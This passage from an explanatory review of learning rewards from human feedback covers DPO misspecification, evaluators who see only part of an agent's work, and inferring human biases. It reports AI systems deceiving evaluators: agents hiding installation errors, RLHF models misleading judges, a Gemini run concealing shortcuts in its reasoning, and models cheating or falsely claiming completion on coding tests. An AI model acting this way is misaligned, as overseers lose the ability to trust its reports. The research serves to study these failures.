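as the reward for answer y. Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and β is now the weight of the penalty for moving away from the start. If a policy could give any probability to any answer, DPO and RLHF would have the same solution. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so most reward functions don't correspond to any policy it can represent. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then converges to the closest reward function it can represent, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

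In one example, three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can't make A more likely without making B less likely. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Suppose 80% of the comparisons are between A and C, and each of the other pairs makes up 10%. People usually prefer A to C, so the best fit has a positive θ. With β = 1, the probability of B, the best answer, falls from 33% to 24%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.91. If most comparisons were between A and B, training would make θ negative and the average reward would rise.

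RLHF with an accurate reward model would also have made B more likely, because it increases average reward over the policy's own answers, regardless of how often people compared each pair. Gopalan and colleagues therefore add variables to DPO that absorb the part of the reward the policy can't represent. They tested this method, AuxDPO, on Llama 3.1 8B with a benchmark of questions from many subjects. After training on a separate set of general preference data, the model answered 39.3% correctly, compared with 27.1% for ordinary DPO and 25.4% before training. We would expect this improvement if misspecification were holding DPO back, but it could have other causes.

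### Goals that no reward function expresses

Giving the learner more parameters won't help if no reward function can express the goal. The reward functions in this theory are Markov, which means the reward for a step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov reward functions generally can't express three kinds of goal.

Some preferences that no reward function fits involve a trade-off between several rewards. Suppose option A gives one person a benefit of 1 and a second person nothing, while option B gives the second person 1 and the first nothing. The goal is to make the smaller of the two expected benefits as large as possible. A coin flip between A and B gives each person 0.5 on average, so it meets this goal better than either option alone. But the expected reward of a coin flip is the average of the rewards for A and B, so no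 reward function can rank it above both. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality and sees someone choose each option half the time will infer that A and B are equally good. An agent with that reward function could then choose A every time and leave the second person with nothing.

Risk aversion is the second kind. Someone who is cautious about their total earnings values the next coin less if they already have many, but a Markov reward gives the same amount for it regardless, unless the state records the total so far. The third kind concerns what an agent could do, such as an instruction to always be able to return to a charging station. The agent's steps don't always show whether it is obeying, because it may be able to return without ever doing so.

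### Learning preferences without a reward

One response to these results is to model the probability that people prefer one answer to another for every pair, rather than compress preferences into a single score. Such a model can represent cycles. Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues describe, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy can be a mixture. In the example where 70% prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, it gives each answer a third of the time. In Xing's example it always chooses A, because most people prefer A to each of the others.

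Nash learning also achieves the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues prove possible, whatever the starting policy and however developers choose the pairs. This is an advantage over RLHF, whose distortion has no upper limit for some ways of choosing pairs. But the guarantee still allows a distortion of 2.34 when β = 4.6, because Nash learning can't recover information that the comparisons lack. In the 60/40 example, if everyone picks what they prefer, Nash learning chooses A, just as RLHF does. Near-copies of an answer can still affect the result, although exact copies can't.

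A more flexible model doesn't correct people's mistakes either. If most evaluators pick a long, wrong answer over a short, correct one, Nash learning will give the long one. Xing similarly argues that a general preference model may capture what people choose but not what they would choose after careful thought, because choices alone can't distinguish a small difference in value from a large one that people overlooked.

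## What happens when evaluators cannot see or understand everything they judge?

People's comparisons can be perfectly consistent and still mislead a learner, because people judge what they think happened. Someone who asks an AI agent to install software may see only a log of its work, and may not read all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns from such a person.

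### People score what they believe happened

Let τ be a complete run of the agent, G(τ) its true return, and O(τ) the part that the evaluator sees. Having seen an observation o, the evaluator gives each possible run a probability B(τ | o), and values the observation at the average return under that belief:

V(o) = Σ B(τ | o) · G(τ), summing over runs τ

They then choose between two observations by the Bradley–Terry formula, preferring o₁ to o₂ with probability σ(V(o₁) − V(o₂)).

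A standard learner assumes that the evaluator saw everything. It looks for scores Ĝ such that σ(Ĝ(τ₁) − Ĝ(τ₂)) matches the observed choice rate for every pair of runs. Since σ never takes the same value twice, this requires

Ĝ(τ₁) − Ĝ(τ₂) = V(O(τ₁)) − V(O(τ₂))

So with unlimited data, Ĝ(τ) equals V(O(τ)) plus a constant, which means the learner scores each run by how good it looks. These scores fit the data perfectly, so no test for misfit will reveal the mistake. Lang and colleagues note that DPO has the same problem.

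Evaluators can make these errors even when their beliefs are reasonable. If they knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, their overestimates of some runs would cancel their underestimates of others, and they would value the policy correctly on average. But they would have to update their beliefs as training changes the policy. Suppose nine in ten logs without error messages currently come from runs where nothing failed. An evaluator who knows this will rate such logs highly. If training then teaches the agent to suppress error messages, that figure will no longer hold.

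### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Let J(π) be a policy's true expected return and J_obs(π) its apparent one, the average of V(O(τ)) over the policy's runs. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which evaluators overestimate its runs, counting underestimated runs as zero, and let E⁻(π) be the average underestimate, defined in the same way. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

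- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better, and evaluators overrate it more.
- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower E⁻ but also a lower J. It gives up true reward to avoid being underrated.

The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor reporting on last week's work. Fifteen minutes would be enough. The longer report leaves the advisor better informed, but wastes time the two of them could have spent planning the next steps.

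Suppose that π* is truly optimal but doesn't look optimal, and that π_obs looks optimal but isn't. If observations depend deterministically on what happened, RLHF with unlimited data will favour a policy like π_obs, and Lang and colleagues prove that π_obs must show at least one of the two failures relative to π*. The proof is short. For any policy,

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

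This argument doesn't depend on why the scores are wrong, so the same classification would apply to any wrong reward function. The theorem doesn't show that either failure is common or large. The definitions also don't require the agent to intend anything. In some cases that Lang and colleagues construct, the policy has no control over its luck but still conceals bad luck or gives up reward to reveal good luck.

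### A failed installation that nobody sees

In one of their examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can now stop or try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Stopping gives a total return of 1, a successful installation gives 11, and a failed one gives −4. The agent can also suppress error messages during the attempt. If it does, a failure leaves the same log as stopping and gives a return of −4 − r, where r is how much people dislike hidden failures.

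When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator suspects with probability q that the agent hid a failure. They therefore value the log at

(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−4 − r) = 1 − q(5 + r)

Evaluators score a visible failure at −4. Hiding failures improves the agent's score if 1 − q(5 + r) > −4, which means q < 5/(5 + r), where q is the probability evaluators assign to a hidden failure when the log is quiet. With r = 1, hiding failures improves the score unless q is at least 83%.

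The table shows the returns for r = 1 in two situations.

| Situation | Policy | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success, q = 50% | Stop | 1 | −2 |
| | Install openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| | Install with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |
| 10% chance of success, q = 90% | Stop | 1 | −4.4 |
| | Install openly | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| | Install with errors hidden | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When an installation has a 50% chance of success, RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. When the chance is 10% and evaluators are very suspicious, RLHF leads to overjustification, in which the agent attempts the installation only because stopping would look like a cover-up.

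Evaluators can't fix the second situation by being more or less suspicious. An attempt with hidden errors leaves either a visible success or the same log as stopping, so it looks better than stopping for every value of q. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated evaluator's choices, with a 50% chance of success and a range of values for q and r. The agents switched from hiding errors to installing openly exactly where the formula predicts.

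In a companion example, an agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a numerical library. By default the log records only failures, so a quiet log can mean that the installation succeeded. Evaluators who are too confident that a quiet log means success train the agent to skip NumPy. Those who are not confident enough train it to print a long report of its success, which they would rather not read. No level of confidence makes the default installation look best, because it leaves either the same log as skipping NumPy or a visible failure.

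### What remains ambiguous when the learner knows what people saw

Suppose the learner knows exactly what evaluators saw and what they believed. It can now recover V(o) for every observation, up to a constant, and has to work back to the true returns. It can't detect any change G′ to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs:

Σ B(τ | o) · G′(τ) = 0 for every observation o

G′ must also be a change that some reward function could produce by assigning a number to each state. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave only these changes and an added constant undetermined. If G′ = 0 is the only solution, only the constant remains undetermined.

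In the CUDA example it doesn't. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, and the true return is 11 either way. Suppose evaluators think that the agent had suppressed them in 10% of successes. The learner could then settle on a return of 20 for those successes and 10 for the others, because the average is still 11:

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11

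An agent optimised for these returns would suppress error messages, even though the learner models the evaluator perfectly. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than naive RLHF.

The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, because the same states occur in several runs. After installing Python, the agent can skip NumPy or install it quietly, and these are the only two runs that evaluators can confuse. Other runs show how much a failed NumPy installation lowers a run's value when the agent tries it before Python, and the value of installing Python and then failing to install NumPy. Adding that loss back to the second value gives the value of installing Python and stopping. The learner already has the average value of the two runs that look alike, so it can calculate the value of the quiet success. This assumes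 that a failure lowers the value by the same amount before and after Python is installed.

Lang and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner in four versions of these examples. They trained both on a simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities, so there was no sampling error. The standard learner never found the best policy, while the one that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four versions. It failed in one version of the CUDA example because of the ambiguity. The other CUDA version was also ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the learner's success there to luck.

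### Learners that have to guess the hidden state

Where the ambiguity vanishes, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned returns. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a related problem in which the learner can't see the true state either. For instance, a conversational system receives a user's words but not their goals. The learner builds a model of how the hidden state changes and what signals it produces, and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the state at each step. It then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to the states it believes occurred. The paper assumes people choose according to the beliefs a correct model would give, so the mistaken beliefs are the learner's.

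Zolnouri and Cayci bound the error in the learned reward by a sum of three terms. The first is a sampling term, which disappears as comparisons accumulate. The second is a bias from the regularisation that keeps the fit stable. The third comes from the inexact model of the world, and better data about how the world works can reduce it, but more comparisons don't.

How large this last term gets depends on whether errors in the belief build up. Zolnouri and Cayci show that the average error after t steps is at most

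c · (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α), where α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

Here c is proportional to the errors in the model's parameters. κ_P runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the possible next states overlap when the agent takes the same action in two different states, using the pair of states with the least overlap. κ_Φ measures the least overlap between the signals that two states produce. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, α is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 2c. If both are 0.5, α is 1.25 and the theorem doesn't apply, because it requires α < 1.

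The guarantee therefore holds only if the past soon stops mattering, but many hidden facts that evaluators care about persist. For example, if a failed installation stays failed and a successful one stays successful, the two states have no next state in common, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1.

### What approval has trained into AI systems

In an early case from OpenAI in 2017, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

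In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. The tasks were reading-comprehension questions and programming problems whose correct answers the researchers knew. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs. The models were small by today's standards, but the experiment measured approval and correctness separately, which ordinary feedback data don't allow.

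*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run. The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives details of the run, which was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

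If those features track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it took without mentioning them rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored the vocabulary alone would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned. This is what deceptive inflation would look like in practice, although the evidence comes from small runs.

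*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Such behaviour would earn approval from an evaluator who didn't check, but the figures don't show how much of it comes from training on flawed approval.

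### Errors that evaluators share

Evaluators can also see everything and still not understand it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of judges who read a program but can't tell whether it will run. Lang's model can treat this as another gap in what evaluators know. The agenda also covers errors that more information wouldn't necessarily correct, including cognitive biases, limited attention, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots. Someone with a moral blind spot may know exactly what happened and still value it wrongly.

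AISI asks whether pooling several people's judgements, or giving more weight to confident ones, would help. Pooling works well when people's mistakes are independent, but if 25 people all overlook the same flaw, their pooled judgement is no better than one person's. Weighting by confidence helps only if people who miss the flaw are less confident than people who notice it.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the same institute, argue that shared errors are most serious on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge badly in systematic ways. Not all fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise. People can reliably tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, but they find it much harder to judge what a set of experiments implies about the safety of an AI system. Scientific communities have made such shared errors before. Nineteenth-century physicists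 widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiment and a new theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with AI agents that do safety research, where waiting for events to expose a mistake could mean deploying a dangerous system.

They also argue that training for approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Suppose that out of 1,000 research reports, 100 contain an obvious error and another 100 a subtle one, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They miss 100 of the 200 errors. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 10 obvious and 90 subtle errors remain, and reviewers miss 82 of these 100. The reports now contain fewer errors, but a favourable review is weaker evidence that a report has none.

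In this example, the number of unnoticed errors falls from 100 to 82. It would rise if subtle errors helped win approval, for instance because a persuasive wrong argument is easier to produce than a correct one. This more worrying case seems to fit Google's training run, since silent shortcuts became about four times as common.

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why an AI system's errors may be harder to catch than a human researcher's. An agent might choose a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. A person is unlikely to make this mistake, and a reviewer may not look for it. Models that share weights and training data also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from a similar model adds less than one from an independent reviewer.

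More feedback of the same kind can't correct such errors. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives. One is to train on tasks that people can judge and hope that good performance carries over to tasks they can't. The other is to break hard tasks into parts that people can judge. They regard both as unsolved. In one version of the second approach, two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. AISI notes that when OpenAI tried debate with human debaters, dishonest ones could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

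## Can the learner find out how people err and correct for it?

So far, a learner could correct for people's mistakes only if it already knew a good deal about them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate people's mistakes from their goals, however much of it the learner observes.

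### Every goal fits the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns reward functions into policies. The planner represents all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies this equation.

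Even if the learner knows a person's policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, it can't rule out any reward function. Every reward function is consistent with π if the person's planner returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose a person always picks A over B and C. These explanations all fit:

| Planner | Rewards for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| Picks the best option | (2, 1, 0) |
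| Picks the worst option | (−2, −1, 0) |
| Picks A out of habit | Any |

An agent that adopted the second explanation and optimised its rewards well would choose C, the worst option under the first.

Noisy choices don't help. In a one-step choice, the Boltzmann formula depends only on the product of β and the reward, so rewards of (2, 1, 0) with β = 1 produce the same choices as (−2, −1, 0) with β = −1. Mistakes were informative earlier because the learner assumed that β was positive. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help either, although it can remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping. Someone who pursues the opposite goal and always gets it backwards acts like a sensible person in every one of them, and would also answer questions about their goals like one, since a policy covers what people say as well as what they do.

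Without assumptions about the planner, an agent can't guarantee that its regret will be less than half of the maximum possible. Suppose its policy earns a return 30% of the way from the worst to the best under R. Under −R, the same policy's return is 70% of the way from the worst to the best. Its regret is therefore 70% of the maximum if R is the true reward and 30% if −R is. These two figures add up to 100% for any policy, so they can't both be below 50%.

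### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

If a planner and reward function together explain a policy, applying the planner to the reward function generates that policy. This takes one short instruction, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some useless pairs require little beyond the policy, so they are among the simplest that fit. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always returns the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.

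The right pair is probably more complex, because it has to specify which parts of a person's behavior come from their goals and which come from errors. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the right pair would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people from different cultures judge rationality differently, and that individuals change their minds about it. They conclude that the right pair probably contains information that the policy lacks. This conclusion is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined the right pair.

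The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) explains a policy, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that flips the sign of the reward function and then applies p. The second pair needs only two extra minus signs, so its complexity is about the same.

Even small differences in length could matter, because a common rule halves an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit. Under this rule, 20 extra bits make an explanation about a million times less likely. But the difference depends on the programming language and may not favour the right pair. If "take the maximum" and "take the minimum" are equally short commands, simplicity gives no reason to prefer a goal to its opposite.

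### What people assume about each other

People routinely infer what others want, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this agreement requires shared "normative assumptions", which people can't have learned from observation alone.

They illustrate the problem with a poker hand. Alice has a very strong hand that Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards. She matches his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he does have them. Most observers could tell which by seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but only because they assume she acts sensibly on what she knows. Inspecting the algorithm in her head might also settle the question, if someone could work out what its parts mean.

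An assumption can also restrict the kinds of error that the learner considers. Chan and colleagues found that a known bias can then make behaviour more informative. In one of their examples, a rational person stays away from a hole near two rewards, whichever reward is larger, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The learner infers which reward is larger from the assumption of optimism as much as from the behaviour.

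### Learning biases from demonstrations

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a learner has to assume. They assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. This alone isn't enough, because someone could consistently pursue the opposite of what they want, so the researchers tried two additional assumptions.

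In the first method, the learner knows the true rewards for some tasks. It trains a neural network to imitate how the person plans on those tasks, then uses the network to infer the rewards for the other tasks. In the second method, the learner assumes the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to plan like a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

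Shah and colleagues used 14 × 14 mazes with seven squares that gave or took away reward. They simulated 12 demonstrators, including short-sighted, overconfident and hyperbolically discounting ones, with and without Boltzmann noise. Each learner received 8,000 policies, and the first method also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows how much true reward an optimal planner earned when it planned with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

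| Method | All 12 demonstrators | Overconfident, no noise | Boltzmann noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 67.0 | 87.5 | 8.5 |
| Assume Boltzmann-rationality | 79.7 | 70.7 | 90.7 |
| Learn biases, some rewards known | 89.5 | 82.1 | 91.4 |
| Learn biases, starting from optimality | 86.4 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
| Learn biases, no such starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Assume optimality, with an exact planner | 71.9 | 97.5 | 8.7 |

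The learner with no such starting point found almost worthless rewards but predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the maze walls and left the rewards in place, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 62% and 64% for the two methods that worked. Predicting behaviour well, even in new mazes, was therefore no evidence that the learned rewards were right.

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning biases helps much less than using a neural network as the planner hurts. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, and the network trained with some known rewards earned 86.9%. The exact planner also did better with biased demonstrators who made no random errors. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works in such cases because the demonstrator still reaches the best square eventually, and knowing that square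 is enough to do well. But the exact planner failed badly with most of the noisy demonstrators, and on average it did worse than both methods that learned biases successfully. The results support learning biases more than the paper's conclusion suggests, at least for simulated people who plan the same way in thousands of mazes.

### Differences that people may not have noticed

Comparisons have a similar ambiguity. Besides attention, Xing's model includes a default tendency η, such as a liking for long answers, so the log odds that people prefer one answer to another are

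ℓ = η + β · Δ

where Δ is the true difference in reward and β is the attention it gets. If 60% of people choose the long answer over the short one, ℓ is about 0.41, which fits all of these explanations:

| True advantage of the long answer (Δ) | Attention (β) | Default (η) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.41 |

Xing proves that any rewards and any levels of attention fit any set of choice probabilities, because the default η can always be set to ℓ − βΔ. If defaults were ruled out, the better answer in each pair would be the one that most people choose, and only the sizes of the differences would remain unknown. This would correct the ranking in Xing's earlier example, where most people chose correctly in every pair. But it would make the results worse for evaluators who really do favour long answers.

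Other measurements can add information that choices lack. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The choices carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed difference between the bars, but only 0.0001 bits about its size. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. An extra second looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as one step in accuracy, although people may also look longer at what they are about to choose.

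Xing suggests that response times could distinguish near-ties from large differences that people failed to detect. The experiment doesn't establish this, because people could see the bars clearly. Someone who overlooks a security flaw in a program may take as long as someone comparing two equally good programs.

### Working back from what evaluators believed

In the NumPy example, a learner given the evaluators' beliefs could recover what they wanted. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, generalise that model by replacing beliefs about complete runs with beliefs about features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a vulnerability. In their version, an output's true value is the sum of its features' strengths, each weighted by how much the person cares about that feature. The person's score uses the same weights, but the strengths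 they believe are present.

Suppose an evaluator gives 5 points to a valid program without noticing its vulnerability. If they have never noticed a vulnerability in any program, their scores don't show how much they dislike one. A learner could even conclude that the evaluator likes vulnerabilities. Now suppose they notice one in another valid program and give that program −3. The learner can infer that validity is worth 5 and a vulnerability −8, so the first program was also worth −3.

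Lang and Forré prove that the learner can recover the value of every possible output if each output's true features are a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believed they saw. The evaluator may misjudge some outputs as long as their beliefs about others make these sums possible. But the learner has to know which features matter, how strongly each output really has them and how strongly the evaluator believed it had them. In the example, the learner must recognise a flaw that the evaluator missed and know that they missed it. The main theory also assumes that people can give numerical scores.

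Nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about, but Lang and Forré show that a model broader than the correct one can be enough. It must be able to represent every combination of true values and scores that the correct model allows. If the feedback then leaves only one possible set of values, those values are correct. A broader model is more likely to include the truth but can leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, in the hope that human concepts are weighted sums of its features. They present this as a preliminary proposal for later experiments.

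### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. A viewer may try many genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the viewer's average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. The learner can then predict that the viewer's latest choice is the best one. If the viewer loses at most f(T) in total over T choices, and no single choice can lose more than 1, acting on these predictions loses at most 1 + f(T). With f(T) = √T, this bound is 101 over 10,000 choices, or about 0.01 per choice.

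The learner doesn't have to know how the viewer learns, but it finds out only which option is best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that its average error in estimating the sizes of the rewards will shrink to zero.

A stronger result holds under the stronger assumption that the person always chooses Boltzmann-rationally according to their current estimates, and that these estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough. If the learner also knows β and the sum of the rewards, it can infer the rewards from the share of choices that went to each option. Neither result applies if the person has a bias that never fades.

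### Testing for a bias by forcing failures

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies permanent biases. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success, and an AI system sees only the choices. Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. Options that succeed 20% and 60% of the time then seem to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. The user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options really succeed at those higher rates, provided both start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way. The system can't tell the two users apart, however long it watches, unless it also learns something about the real outcomes.

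A user with confirmation bias, by contrast, dismisses more failures as they become more confident in an option, so they may stay with a bad option forever. In one simulation, users with this bias lost 17 times as much reward over 1,000 choices as unbiased users did.

Biechy and colleagues prove that an AI system can detect this bias by making the user's favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives the option up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to classify about 95% of users correctly from their next choice, if both types were equally common, although the theorem guaranteed success only after 260 failures.

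The proof assumes that the system knows the form of the bias and the user's current beliefs, and that a biased user already dismisses nearly all failures of the option. The test can't detect a user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, because forced failures look the same to this user as to an unbiased one. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 consecutive failures would be far too disruptive in real use and that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They leave open whether a system could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

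### Knowing which feedback is biased

A developer may know where feedback is unreliable without knowing how. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers two possible worlds whose rewards differ only in a fraction α of cases. In those cases, people's choices lean one way or the other by ε, so one answer wins with a probability of ½ + ε or ½ − ε. Everywhere else, choices are coin flips. If acting on the wrong world costs γ, then after n comparisons every learner has an expected loss, in at least one of the worlds, of at least

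(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε)

If someone flags the special cases, a learner that asks only about those can reduce its expected loss to η after drawing about

(1/(2αε²)) · log(γ/η)

cases. Suppose α is 5%, ε is 0.1 and the target is 1% of γ. The first formula implies that a learner without flags needs at least about 800 comparisons. The second shows that drawing about 4,600 cases, some 230 of them flagged, is enough with flags. Since the first figure is a minimum and the second is merely sufficient, the two together don't prove that flags help. The minimum loss also falls to zero as comparisons accumulate, so the theorem concerns a shortage of data and doesn't establish a lasting error.

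Taken literally, Gaikwad's description of the feedback would lead to a lasting error. In it, people favour the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Suppose there are two answers, their rewards are opposite in the two worlds, and ε is 0.1. The same answer would then win 60% of the time in both worlds, because people are usually right in one and usually wrong in the other. The data would be identical, so flagging unreliable comparisons would not help. The proofs avoid this by assuming that a different answer wins in each world, which describes noisy feedback that is right more often than wrong. The learner therefore needs to know both which comparisons are unreliable and whether people tend to be right or wrong in them, for example from a few cases where someone has established the correct answer.

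### Combining sources that contradict each other

Developers can also draw on several kinds of evidence, such as surveys, comparisons and observed behaviour. If the sources are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities that each one gives to a reward function. This is correct if the model of the human is correct for every source. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) explains that misspecified models can produce conflicting conclusions, and that multiplying their probabilities can give a nonsensical result.

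Suppose users say in a survey that they like short answers, and the learner infers that a short answer is worth 2 points more than a long one, with a standard error of 0.2. When the same users compare answers, they pick the long ones, so the learner infers that a short answer is worth 2 points less, with the same standard error. If both estimates are normally distributed and the learner starts with a flat prior, Bayes' rule gives a difference of 0 with a standard error of 0.14. The learner is now more certain than before, and it concludes that users don't care about length, even though the estimate from each source is ten standard errors from 0.

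More data from one source would shift the combined estimate without making it more reliable. If the learner had nine times as many comparisons, only because they are cheaper to collect than survey answers, the estimate would be −1.6.

A cautious agent could instead choose the policy whose lowest score across the sources is highest. Suppose the survey data give short answers 1 point and long ones −1, the comparisons give the reverse, and both give medium-length answers 0.5. With nine times as many comparisons, Bayes' rule favours long answers, with a combined score of 0.8. The cautious agent chooses medium-length ones, which are acceptable whichever source is right. But under this rule, a low score from one badly mistaken source can rule out a good policy.

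## Does a small average error guarantee a good policy?

Developers typically check a learned reward by measuring its average error on data similar to its training data. Even when the human model is right, this average can be small while errors in rare situations are large, and optimisation can lead a policy into those situations.

Suppose a chatbot can give a good answer worth 5 or a harmful one worth 0. The good answer makes up 99.9% of the training data and the harmful one 0.1%. The reward model scores the good answer correctly but gives the harmful one 10. The average error is only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, yet a policy that maximises the learned reward will always give the harmful answer.

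In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where the reward model has a low error on the data but the policy optimised for it has a large regret. A small STARC distance would rule this out, but a small average error doesn't guarantee one.

### Safe and unsafe data

Fluri and colleagues measure the error of a learned reward as a share of the range of the true reward, averaged over the data distribution D:

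average of |R_H(s, a) − R*(s, a)| / (max R* − min R*)

They call D safe, for a given error limit ε and regret limit L, if every policy that fully optimises a reward function with an average error of at most ε has a regret below L. Regret is again measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

Their first theorem is encouraging. If D includes every action in every state with some positive probability, then for any L above 0 there is an ε small enough to make D safe. As the average error shrinks to zero, the learned reward has to approach the true one everywhere. They prove that this is small enough:

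ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J*)/(range of R*) · min D · L

Here min D is the probability of the rarest state and action in the data. If the chatbot faces the same choice at every step, the discount and the two ranges cancel. With L = 1, the formula then requires an error below about 0.0007. The exact threshold is 0.001, because the harmful answer makes up 0.1% of the data and the reward model has to overrate it by the full range before it scores as well as the other answer. The mistake in the example gives an error of 0.01/5 = 0.002, which is over the threshold.

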